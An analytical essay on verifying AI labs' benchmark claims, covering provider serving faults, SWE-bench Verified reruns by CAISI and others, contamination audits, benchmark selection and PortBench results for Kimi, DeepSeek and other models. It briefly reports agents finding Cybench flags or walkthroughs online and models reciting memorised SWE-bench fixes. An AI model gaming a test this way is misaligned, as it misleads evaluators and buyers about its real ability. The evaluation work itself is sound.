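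The results may exaggerate the difference between Moonshot and its competitors. Moonshot sells access to the official service, which *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes “Kimi K2 Thinking”* (Moonshot AI, 2025) promotes alongside the results. Moonshot also reached the last four providers in the table through OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests on, so some of the errors could have arisen there. Still, Fireworks matched Moonshot's 100%, so an outside provider can serve K2 Thinking without malformed calls.

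Moonshot expanded the tool in April 2026, when it released K2.6, and renamed it the Kimi Vendor Verifier. The verifier first checks that a provider enforces the right settings, then runs tests on images, mathematics, tool calls and software engineering. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each. Moonshot didn't publish the software engineering test, which is the only full agent run in the set.

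A more independent comparison came on 4 August 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index. The company runs the official weights on its own machines, following the developer's instructions, and expresses each provider's score as a percentage of this reference. The index gives equal weight to three tests:

- 500 tool-calling tasks, run three times
- 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, run ten times
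- 25 questions about long documents, run ten times, with about 100,000 tokens of input per question

Artificial Analysis treats a provider as matching the reference if the difference is within a 95% confidence interval. It launched the index with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and added K3 later. The launch list and the additions announced in November include no MiniMax model.

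| Model | Date of results | Services scored | Lowest | Highest | Developer's own service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | August 2026 | 9 | 97% | 107% | 107% |
| Kimi K3 | October 2026 | 10 | 93% | 102% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | October 2026 | 11 | 73% | 100% | – |

The V4 Pro figures come from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro (Reasoning, Max Effort) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* and the K3 figures from its *Kimi K3 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*. The choice of provider now seems to matter much less for these two models than it did for K2 Thinking in its first days. The tests differ, though, so comparing their results can't show how much providers have improved.

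Precision alone doesn't predict how accurately a provider serves GLM-5.2. Three providers advertise 4-bit versions, which scored 73%, 98% and 100% of an 8-bit reference's score in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析*. Output limits seem to explain more of the variation. The services with the tightest limits scored half the reference or less on the exam questions, because they cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. Low-scoring services also tended to produce fewer tokens, so a tester can spot a likely problem by comparing token counts.

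For gpt-oss-120b, the problem showed up in the tool-calling test, where some services scored 22%, against 37% for the reference. A service with that result and perfect scores on the other two tests would still get about 86% overall, so anyone testing agents should look at the tool-calling score separately.

A service that matches the reference may still not be good enough for a long-horizon test, because the index's short tests could easily miss a serving fault that raises the error rate per step from 1% to 2%. By the compounding formula, that fault would cut the success rate on a 100-step task from about 37% to about 13%.

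### Where evaluators run the models

An evaluator can use the developer's own service, pay another provider or host the weights itself. Artificial Analysis (2026) used Moonshot's service to test K3 on office work in July, when the weights weren't yet public. The developer's service is the most likely to have the right template and settings. But it may include software that helps the model and doesn't come with the weights, and the developer can change the model behind it, as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro. The developer also receives every test question, which is a serious problem for a held-out benchmark.

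A third-party provider can agree not to keep the questions, and METR used one for K2 Thinking. The evaluator then depends on that provider's settings and has to check them. Self-hosting keeps the questions private and the weights fixed, but the evaluator has to avoid every fault described above. It is also expensive; Artificial Analysis used eight Nvidia B200 chips for its V4 Pro reference.

A careful public evaluation should self-host by default, at least once the weights are out and the serving software has matured. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* served open models with the version of vLLM and the hardware in use when each model came out. This is a reasonable way to measure what a buyer could get on release day. However, it risks counting early software bugs against the model, and K2 0905 lost more than 80% of its valid tool calls to bugs in its template.

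CAISI (2026) hosted V4 Pro itself on rented H200 and B200 chips. It followed DeepSeek's recommendations for context length, maximum output, temperature, top-p and the system prompt. It also used maximum thinking and preserved the model's earlier reasoning. To rule out serving errors, it first reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. V4 Pro scored 90% in CAISI's run.

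This check is worth doing because badly rounded weights, a low output limit or a missing marker at the start of the model's turn would probably have lowered the score. But each GPQA question needs only one reply and no tools. Two of the three faults in the K2 0905 case affected only conversations with earlier tool calls, so GPQA would not have revealed either. It also would not reveal reasoning lost between requests, because each question takes only one request.

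CAISI's results for K2 Thinking show that a GPQA score is a poor guide to the result of an agent test. CAISI measured 83.8% on GPQA, close to the 84.5% that NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking* lists as the developer's figure. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's score was 56.2%, about 15 points below Moonshot's. CAISI says its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the system prompt, harness and token budget, so the gap doesn't mean it served the model badly. But the close match on GPQA doesn't establish whether those differences or a fault in tool calling caused the gap.

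A major fault in CAISI's V4 Pro test is unlikely, because the model solved 74% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and could hardly have done so if most of its tool calls had failed. A subtler fault is still possible. CAISI could largely settle this by sending the same public tool-calling requests to its own server and to DeepSeek's, while DeepSeek still serves the same model, and publishing the error rates.

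### A checklist for testers

- Record the exact version of the weights and the precision of every part of the model, and compare both with the developer's instructions. This catches unannounced rounding and the wrong model version.
- Print the full prompt that the server builds for a conversation with several earlier tool calls, including one with an empty message. This catches template faults.
- Send a fixed set of tool-calling requests to the test server and the developer's service, and compare the number of calls and the share that are valid. This catches parser faults and calls to tools that don't exist.
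- Set the maximum output explicitly and count the replies that reach it. This catches reasoning cut off before an answer or tool call.
- Put a fact at the start of a prompt close to the advertised context limit and ask for it at the end. This catches a server that silently drops old text.
- Log the temperature and top-p that the server actually uses. This catches defaults that override the tester's settings.
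- Inspect the third or fourth request of an agent run for the reasoning from the earlier ones. This catches a harness or server that drops it.
- Reproduce a developer's score on a test with long answers, such as AIME 2025. This catches rounding damage and memory bugs that build up over thousands of tokens.
- Compare the number of output tokens per task with a trusted reference. This catches a service that runs the model at lower reasoning effort than the tester requested.
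- Reproduce one agent benchmark in the developer's harness before switching to another. This catches faults that appear only after many tool calls.
- Repeat a few tasks at the end of the evaluation. This catches a provider that changed its service during the test.

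## Rerunning the developers' own benchmarks

Once a model is running properly, the simplest check on a developer's score is to repeat the benchmark. For agents, outside testers have done this most often with SWE-bench Verified, and they have usually got lower scores than the developers. If the same tester also scored GPT-5 or Claude below their developers' figures, the test set-up explains at least part of the gap, so a lower score doesn't by itself mean that the developer exaggerated.

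### How SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench work

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Nearly half of them, 231, come from the web framework Django, according to Willison (2026) in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. For each issue, the agent receives the text of the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. Each task has two sets of tests, which the agent never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set already passes and should still pass afterward, which catches fixes that break something else. An agent solves the task only if its code passes every test in both sets, so a partial fix earns no credit. The score is the percentage of tasks solved.

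Testers don't always use all 500 tasks, because some don't run reliably on their machines. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 and reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477. CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 uses 489. These omissions usually have little effect on scores. Epoch calculates that leaving out its 16 tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the benchmark's own leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

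Terminal-Bench tests how well a model works in a real command-line environment (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*). The agent might have to compile an old program or configure a server, and automated tests then check the resulting state of the machine. The tasks are more varied than those in SWE-bench, but there are fewer, so luck affects the score more.

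### How the harness and token budget change a score

CAISI runs its agent tests in Inspect, an evaluation program from UK AISI. CAISI tests every model with Inspect's built-in ReAct (reasoning and acting) agent, a plain version of the agent loop. Moonshot instead uses a private harness that limits how much text its command and editing tools can add to the context.

Small differences of this kind can decide whether an agent passes. Epoch tells the model not to modify the tests, because a sensible fix may fail the hidden tests if the model also renames a function while tidying the code. Epoch also tells the model after every turn how many tokens it has left. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits together and reran key models, whose scores rose significantly. The models hadn't changed, so the improvement came from the set-up, but the rerun doesn't show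 how much each of the three changes contributed.

CAISI limits each attempt by weighted tokens, which it defines as follows in its CAISI report on GLM-5.2:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Output is everything the model writes. Total input is larger than unique input because the model rereads the conversation at every step. The weights resemble the ratios between token prices. At CAISI's listed prices for GPT-5.4 mini, new input costs 17% as much as output, and input stored from an earlier request costs 1.7% as much.

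An agent that writes 1,000 tokens and receives 1,500 tokens of tool results at each step adds 2,500 tokens per step to the conversation. If the harness keeps everything, the model reads about 1,250*n*² tokens in total over *n* steps. If unique input counts each token of the conversation once, the agent uses about 1,575*n* + 25*n*² weighted tokens. CAISI's 2026 budget for a SWE-bench task is 500,000 weighted tokens, which this agent would exhaust after about 113 steps. An agent that writes 2,000 tokens per step would exhaust it after about 86.

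The token limit therefore puts wordy models such as K2 Thinking at a disadvantage, but it probably doesn't stop many SWE-bench runs. If nearly all of M2.5's 3.52 million tokens per task came from rereading, they correspond to about 53 steps of the first agent above, or roughly 150,000 weighted tokens. Only a run much longer than average would reach the limit of 500,000.

Budgets are a bigger problem for longer tasks. The UK's AISI recorded the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 211 software engineering tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. That minimum tends to rise with the time a human needs, although the variation is large. A fixed budget will therefore cut off more attempts at long tasks, which matter most for a long-horizon claim. In a separate experiment on private cyber tasks, AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and the security company Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.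 Both older and newer models did substantially better than they had with ordinary budgets.

### CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI tested K2 Thinking in November 2025 and published the results on 12 December. It ran three agent benchmarks. In CVE-Bench, the agent attacks web applications with known security flaws. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent has to break into a system or decode something to find a hidden string. The third was SWE-bench Verified. These are the percentages of tasks solved, as CAISI reports them:

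| Model | SWE-bench Verified | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 63.0 | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.2 | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 54.8 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 44.6 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| gpt-oss | 42.6 | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

K2 Thinking was behind GPT-5 on all three agent benchmarks, by 7 points on SWE-bench, 15 on CVE-Bench and 34 on Cybench. On CAISI's five tests of knowledge and mathematics, it was at most eight points behind, and slightly ahead on one mathematics test. These results support CAISI's conclusion that the model was weaker as an agent than the leading American models, including Opus 4, which was already six months old.

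CAISI called K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It gained 14 points on CVE-Bench, one on SWE-bench and none on Cybench. CAISI also said the model advanced the open-weight frontier, which is true of SWE-bench and CVE-Bench but not of Cybench, where OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored higher. Cybench has only 40 tasks, though, so a score of 40% from a single run has a standard error of nearly eight points. That is too large to show a difference between K2 Thinking and gpt-oss, but GPT-5's lead is large enough to be convincing.

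CAISI's page on K2 Thinking doesn't state the token budget. It cites CAISI's earlier report on DeepSeek for the method, so the 500,000-token limit from 2026 may not have applied.

### How much of the gap is specific to Kimi

CAISI's SWE-bench score for K2 Thinking is 15.1 points below the 71.3% Moonshot reported. Much of that gap may come from CAISI's set-up rather than an inflated claim, because GPT-5 also scored lower in CAISI's test, at 63.0% compared with the 74.9% OpenAI reported. If that 11.9-point drop is a fair measure of the set-up's effect, only the remaining 3.2 points are specific to Kimi.

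This estimate is less precise because OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks. GPT-5 must have solved about 357 of them. On all 500, its score would have been 71.4% if it had failed the other 23 and 76.0% if it had solved them all. The part specific to Kimi could therefore be from 2 to 7 points, though neither extreme is likely.

Comparing Kimi with DeepSeek V3.1 gives a similar result. Codesota's *DeepSeek-V3.1*, a page in a catalogue of benchmark results, lists the model's score as 66.0%. CAISI measured 54.8%, which is 11.2 points lower. Kimi's drop was 3.9 points larger.

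Anthropic announced a score of 72.5% for Opus 4 in May 2025, and CAISI measured 66.7%, which is 5.8 points lower. K2 Thinking dropped 15.1 points, 9.3 more than Opus 4, so the set-up accounts for well under half of its drop.

Anthropic's own set-up may already have been plain, in which case switching to a basic ReAct agent would lower Opus 4's score less than that of a model whose developer had tuned the harness and prompt for the benchmark. Epoch describes its own SWE-bench prompt as fairly simple and similar to those used for Anthropic's models. If this explains the difference, the extra drop in the Moonshot model's score reflects Moonshot's harness more than any weakness in the model. But Opus 4 may instead cope better with an unfamiliar harness, which would be an advantage for anyone building an agent.

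Sampling error makes the smaller estimates even less certain. If CAISI used 489 tasks, its 56.2% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the other scores have standard errors of about two points each. Treating all four scores in the comparison with GPT-5 as independent gives the 3.2-point difference a standard error of about 4.2 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. The real standard error should be smaller, because all the runs used nearly the same tasks and much of the luck in choosing them cancels out, but calculating it would require the results of every run on every task. The 9.3-point difference from Opus 4 is harder to explain by chance.

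Moonshot's figure probably overstates K2 Thinking's standing against these three models by 3 to 9 points. That matters because Moonshot put the model only 3.6 points behind GPT-5, but it is still much less than the 15 points obtained by comparing the two scores directly.

CAISI had already encountered this problem with DeepSeek. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, found that CAISI's scores for V3.1 on knowledge tests were close to DeepSeek's own, but the SWE-bench scores were "off by a wide margin". Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* summarises CAISI's explanation, which adds tools, datasets and randomness to the usual differences in harness and token budget. These causes are plausible. The summary also calls developers' own scores optimistic, but GPT-5's drop of almost 12 points shows that this isn't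 peculiar to Chinese companies.

CAISI's page on K2 Thinking defines the score as the percentage of tasks solved, but its later GLM-5.2 report defines it as the percentage of relevant test cases passed. Taken literally, the later definition gives partial credit for incomplete fixes. That would raise scores, so it can't explain why CAISI's are low.

A better way to separate the model's effect from the set-up's is to reproduce the developer's agent score in the developer's harness before switching to a common one. The non-profit Center for AI Safety took the first step in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, where it checked its testing system by reproducing OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4 with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Doing the same for K2 Thinking would require Moonshot's in-house harness. An easier test would be to double the token budget in CAISI's agent and see whether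 K2 Thinking gains more than GPT-5.

### Results with one harness for every model

SWE-bench runs its own leaderboard with a single small harness, mini-SWE-agent, which gives each model a command line and a simple loop, with no other tools. Nobody tunes the harness for a particular model, so differences between scores better reflect differences between the models. As Willison points out, this also means that the leaderboard doesn't measure what a model can do with a better prompt or harness. A buyer who plans to use the developer's own coding agent may therefore care more about the developer's score.

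In February 2026, the team tested the newest models. MiniMax M2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 75.8%, compared with 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. Kimi K2.5 scored 71.4% and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 70.8%, close to GPT-5.2's 72.8%.

M2.5 scored 4.4 points below the 80.2% that MiniMax advertised, and three American models fell short of their developers' scores by an average of 4.5 points. Opus 4.5 scored 4.1 points below Anthropic's 80.9%. The leaderboard site Steel.dev lists developer scores of 80.0% for GPT-5.2 and 78.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, and they scored 7.2 and 2.2 points lower. MiniMax's exact score wasn't reproduced in a plain harness, but the results support its claim to be close to the best closed models on this benchmark. This is the strongest independent support for any of the Kimi, DeepSeek or MiniMax coding scores.

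The benchmarking company Vals AI used mini-SWE-agent too. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) has these results for 1 September 2026:

- Claude Opus 5: 97.0%, at $1.29 per task
- DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813: 96.4%, at $0.10 per task
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 96.2%, at $1.15 per task
- Kimi K3: 93.4%, at $0.76 per task

V4 Pro 0813 solved three fewer tasks than Opus 5, for less than a tenth of the cost. K3 solved 18 fewer than Opus 5 and used about 884,000 tokens per task, compared with 512,000 for Sol, though Opus 5 used more than either. Scores this high on this benchmark are suspicious, for reasons explained below, so the models may not be as close as they appear. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark.

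In April, the original V4 Pro scored 74% in CAISI's ReAct agent, below the 80.6% DeepSeek reported. There are no known independent reruns of the developers' SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench tests for K2.6 and M3.

### Independent results on Terminal-Bench

There is much less independent evidence on Terminal-Bench scores. On 7 November 2025, Artificial Analysis ranked K2 Thinking sixth on Terminal-Bench Hard and first or joint first among open-weight models. Terminal-Bench Hard is a different selection of tasks, so the ranking can't confirm or refute Moonshot's 47.1%. It does support the more modest claim that K2 Thinking was the best open model for this kind of work, or tied for best, and trailed five closed ones.

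Vals AI later ranked K2 Thinking 24th of 46 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 30th of 37 on SWE-bench. These rankings are a weak check on Moonshot's claim because Vals AI ran the model at a temperature of 0.6, although Moonshot recommends 1.0, and limited its output to 32,000 tokens. The rankings may also include many models that came out after K2 Thinking. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 result has a margin of about five points either way, which is larger than K2 Thinking's 3.3-point lead over GPT-5 in Moonshot's Terminal-Bench table.

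The table below brings the reruns together. All rows are for SWE-bench Verified except the last, and the differences are in percentage points.

| Model | Developer's score | Independent score | Difference | Tester, date and harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 56.2% | −15.1 | CAISI, November 2025, ReAct agent |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 63.0% | −11.9 | CAISI, same comparison |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 66.0% | 54.8% | −11.2 | CAISI, same comparison |
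| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 66.7% | −5.8 | CAISI, same comparison |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 75.8% | −4.4 | SWE-bench, February 2026, mini-SWE-agent |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 72.8% | −7.2 | SWE-bench, February 2026, mini-SWE-agent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.8% | −4.1 | SWE-bench, February 2026, mini-SWE-agent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.0% | 75.8% | −2.2 | SWE-bench, February 2026, mini-SWE-agent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | – | 96.4% | – | Vals AI, September 2026, mini-SWE-agent |
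| Kimi K3 | – | 93.4% | – | Vals AI, September 2026, mini-SWE-agent |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Terminal-Bench) | 47.1% | Sixth place | – | Artificial Analysis, November 2025, on Terminal-Bench Hard |

### Why OpenAI and Epoch AI stopped trusting SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by paying software engineers to remove bad tasks from an older set. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. It said it did so because many of the remaining tests were faulty and some of the answers were in models' training data.

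OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that the issue never mentioned. One task requires a tool to read Python's type hints, but its tests look for a function called "get_annotation". A working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests also cover two others that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

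These 82 tasks give the benchmark an error rate of 16.4%, even if every task OpenAI didn't audit is sound. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the rate at 5–10%. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although its page still gives the old estimate.

The second problem is contamination, which means that a model has trained on the test material. All the tasks come from public projects, and the correct fixes are public too. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change and the comment next to it, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task from only its identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the issue didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed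 that it remembered the setting from Django's release notes.

OpenAI has some stake in the matter, since its competitor Anthropic held the highest score at the time. But OpenAI published the faulty tests and the fixes that models recited from memory, so others can check them. The most striking example of memorisation also came from OpenAI's own model.

The audit makes the Vals AI results from September look odd. K3 failed about 33 of the 500 tasks. If 82 tasks have serious faults, K3 must have passed at least 49 of them. V4 Pro 0813 failed about 18, so it must have passed at least 64, and Opus 5 must have passed at least 67. Vals AI may have used corrected tests, and a very capable model might sometimes guess what a faulty test requires. Otherwise, the most likely explanation is that the models memorized the original fixes. This applies to the American models as much as to the Chinese ones,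 so the scores give little reason to think either group is ahead.

Contamination undermines the scores themselves more than the earlier comparison between CAISI's and the developers' scores. A model that remembers some of the fixes can use them in either harness, so memory should raise both scores and largely cancel out in the difference. But even an exact reproduction of Moonshot's 71.3% wouldn't show that K2 Thinking could fix 71% of similar bugs in code it had never seen.

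OpenAI didn't include any Kimi, DeepSeek or MiniMax model in its contamination test. Anyone with the weights could repeat the test on K3 or V4 Pro 0813. A tester could also compare the two models' success rates on the 82 faulty tasks and on the rest. OpenAI recommended moving to SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation and no model that could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Those tasks also come from a public set, so the same problem could develop there.

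## Testing on tasks the developer did not choose

Testing a model on tasks the developer didn't pick is a stricter check than rerunning the developer's benchmarks, and using tasks the developer has never seen is stricter still. CAISI did both with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but 34 points behind on a private software test. A small OpenAI model dropped by about as much between the two tests, so the results are better evidence that SWE-bench hides differences between models than that DeepSeek trained its model for the public benchmark.

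### How an advertised list can flatter a model

A company might test a model on 40 benchmarks and publish the 20 best results. Together, those results could overstate the model's ability even if every score is accurate. If the model's lead over a rival varies between tests with a standard deviation of 10 points, publishing only the better half raises the average lead by about 8 points. This selection needn't be deliberate, since a company that works mostly on coding will have mostly coding results to publish.

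Leakage means that the model has access to the answers. The answers may be in its training data, as with the SWE-bench fixes that OpenAI's audit found, or an agent may look them up during the test. CAISI found that agents had solved Cybench challenges by finding the hidden strings or walkthroughs online. CAISI also gave agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so they could install software, which let them look for newer versions of the code with the bug already fixed. A tester can therefore cause a leak even if the developer's training data is clean.

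A developer can also train for a style of test without using any of its tasks. For SWE-bench, it could generate thousands of bug reports with hidden tests and reward the model for passing them. The model would get better at fixing small bugs in Python projects, but perhaps no better at writing a whole program. The slang for training aimed at test scores is "benchmaxxing". In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi argues that better benchmarks have made the crudest forms less useful, but that a company can still concentrate on the abilities that benchmarks measure. He expects K3's scores to modestly overstate its practical ability for this reason.

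These explanations predict different results when a tester changes the tasks. The table shows the expected effect on a model's standing against its rivals, assuming the rivals don't have the same advantage.

| Change to the test | Selection | Leakage | Training for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised tasks with the details changed | No change | Worse | No change |
| New tasks in the same style | No change | Worse | No change |
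| Public tests that the developer left out | Worse | Little change, if those tasks leaked too | Worse if the style is unfamiliar |
| New tasks that need the same skill in an unfamiliar format | Little change | Worse | Worse |

The second row is the most useful for detecting leakage. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, allowed a test of this kind. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had 28 of the 48 hardest problems in the old version, with their solutions, while Epoch kept the other 20 private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 across two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen. Without leakage, about three of the eight should have come from that group. There is no sign that OpenAI's access helped, though eight problems are too few to rule out a small effect.

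Accusations against the Chinese developers rarely come with evidence of this kind. Semafor's *View*, an opinion piece about K3, calls benchmarks "take-home tests" that are fairly easy to cheat on, but it offers no evidence that Moonshot cheated.

### CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's evaluation, published on 1 May 2026, used nine benchmarks. CAISI says it committed to the overall suite in advance, which would have kept it from dropping a test because V4 Pro did well on it. An advance commitment doesn't guarantee a balanced suite, and CAISI doesn't cite a dated public copy of the commitment.

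CAISI describes two of the nine as held-out and uncontaminated. One is PortBench, which it built itself. The other is the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning from the ARC Prize Foundation, whose tasks only a few third parties may have seen. The scores are percentages:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software, agent | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
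| PortBench | Software, agent | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity, agent | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (partly estimated) |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
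| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, so the suite didn't cover only DeepSeek's weaknesses. But the mathematics tests consist of school-competition problems on which every model scored at least 90%, which leaves little room for a stronger model to score much higher.

The large gaps are on PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2, none of which appears in DeepSeek's technical report. DeepSeek reported results for V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5, a model about eight months old.

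CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges that CAISI took from an Arizona State University platform. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of them and used a statistical model to estimate its score on the full set at 32%. CAISI gives no margin of error for this estimate, which makes the 14-point gap to Opus 4.6 less certain, but even a large error would not close the 39-point gap to GPT-5.5. V4 Pro therefore fell far behind on this public benchmark as well as on PortBench, which is not public.

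### What an agent has to do in PortBench

In PortBench, an agent has to rewrite a working command-line program in a different programming language. For example, it might receive a file-searching tool written in C and have to produce a Rust version that behaves the same way. The agent has to read the original, work out what every option does, write the new version and get it running. Hidden tests then check the result.

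According to CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2, a PortBench score is the maximum percentage of hidden test cases that the new program passes. V4 Pro could have scored 44% by getting every program partly working, or by finishing some and failing completely on others, so the score doesn't show what share of the programs it ported successfully.

Partial credit makes PortBench more forgiving than a task in which one mistake means failure. Most design decisions have also already been made in the original program. But the agent still has to keep track of a whole program instead of one bug, which makes PortBench closer than SWE-bench to the long jobs that developers advertise. CAISI hasn't said how long the tasks take a skilled human, so a PortBench score can't be converted into a task length.

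ProgramBench is a similar public benchmark with 200 tasks, which bencalvert04 adapted for another test system in *programbench*. Each task gives the agent only a compiled program and its documentation. The agent has to rebuild the program from scratch, and hidden tests compare the behaviour of the two versions. K3 ranked first on this benchmark in Moonshot's own results, as The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*.

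Running K3 on PortBench would be a good test of its lead on ProgramBench. The programs in ProgramBench come from popular open-source projects, so the models have probably seen much of the original code in training. PortBench's tasks are nearly the same kind but private, so if K3's lead disappeared there, leakage would be a likely reason. CAISI's published tables have no PortBench score for any Kimi or MiniMax model, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cybersecurity.

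### Could PortBench simply be harder?

V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench and by 34 on PortBench. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase of about 27 points, which has a standard error of roughly 7, calculated from the standard errors CAISI published in July.

A harder test can widen the gap between models, but the effect here should be small if the difficulty affects all models alike. GPT-5.5's odds of success fell from 81:19 to 78:22, a drop of about 17%. The same drop in odds would take V4 Pro from 74% to 70%. The compounding formula gives the same figure: if PortBench tasks were just long enough to lower GPT-5.5 from 81% to 78%, V4 Pro should score about 70%, but it scored 44%. Both calculations are rough because PortBench gives partial credit, but the 26-point shortfall is far too large for that to matter much.

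However, this argument uses GPT-5.5's results to measure difficulty, and the other models' results suggest that GPT-5.5 is the outlier. The next table combines CAISI's results from May and July, and includes Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model than Opus 4.8.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 | −3.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 | −9.5 |
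| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 | −19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 | −26.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 | −29.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 | −32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 | −33.6 |

The most informative comparison is with GPT-5.4 mini, which scored almost the same as V4 Pro on SWE-bench and slightly lower on PortBench. If leaked fixes or narrow training inflated V4 Pro's SWE-bench score, they must have inflated GPT-5.4 mini's by about as much. That is possible, because OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had memorised some of the fixes, but in that case the problem would not be specific to DeepSeek.

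The result also depends on which model V4 Pro is compared with. Its deficit against Opus 4.8 grows only slightly, from 13.5 points to 16.9. Against Opus 4.6, it grows from 5 points to 16, though part of that increase could be due to chance.

SWE-bench's faulty tests probably account for some of the growth in the gap. If 10% of its tasks can't be passed honestly, GPT-5.5 solved 90% of the rest and V4 Pro 82%. GPT-5.5's odds of success are then 1.9 times V4 Pro's, up from 1.5 times without the correction. On PortBench, its odds are 4.5 times V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview also seem unusually good at rebuilding whole programs, which SWE-bench barely tests.

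A buyer who saw V4 Pro close behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench and expected the same on bigger jobs would therefore be disappointed, but so would a buyer who expected the same of GPT-5.4 mini. A tester could look for an advantage specific to DeepSeek by collecting bugs fixed after V4 Pro's release, turning them into SWE-bench-style tasks and checking whether V4 Pro's score drops further than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI could study difficulty by grouping the PortBench programs by size. A gap that widened steadily with size would suggest that V4 Pro has trouble with length, while a constant gap would suggest that it is weak at porting in general.

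### What the work costs

V4 Pro looks better when price is taken into account. To find an American model of similar ability and price for comparison, CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI could compare, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more.

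CAISI multiplied the tokens that each model used by its developer's prices:

| Price per million tokens | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input stored from an earlier request | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

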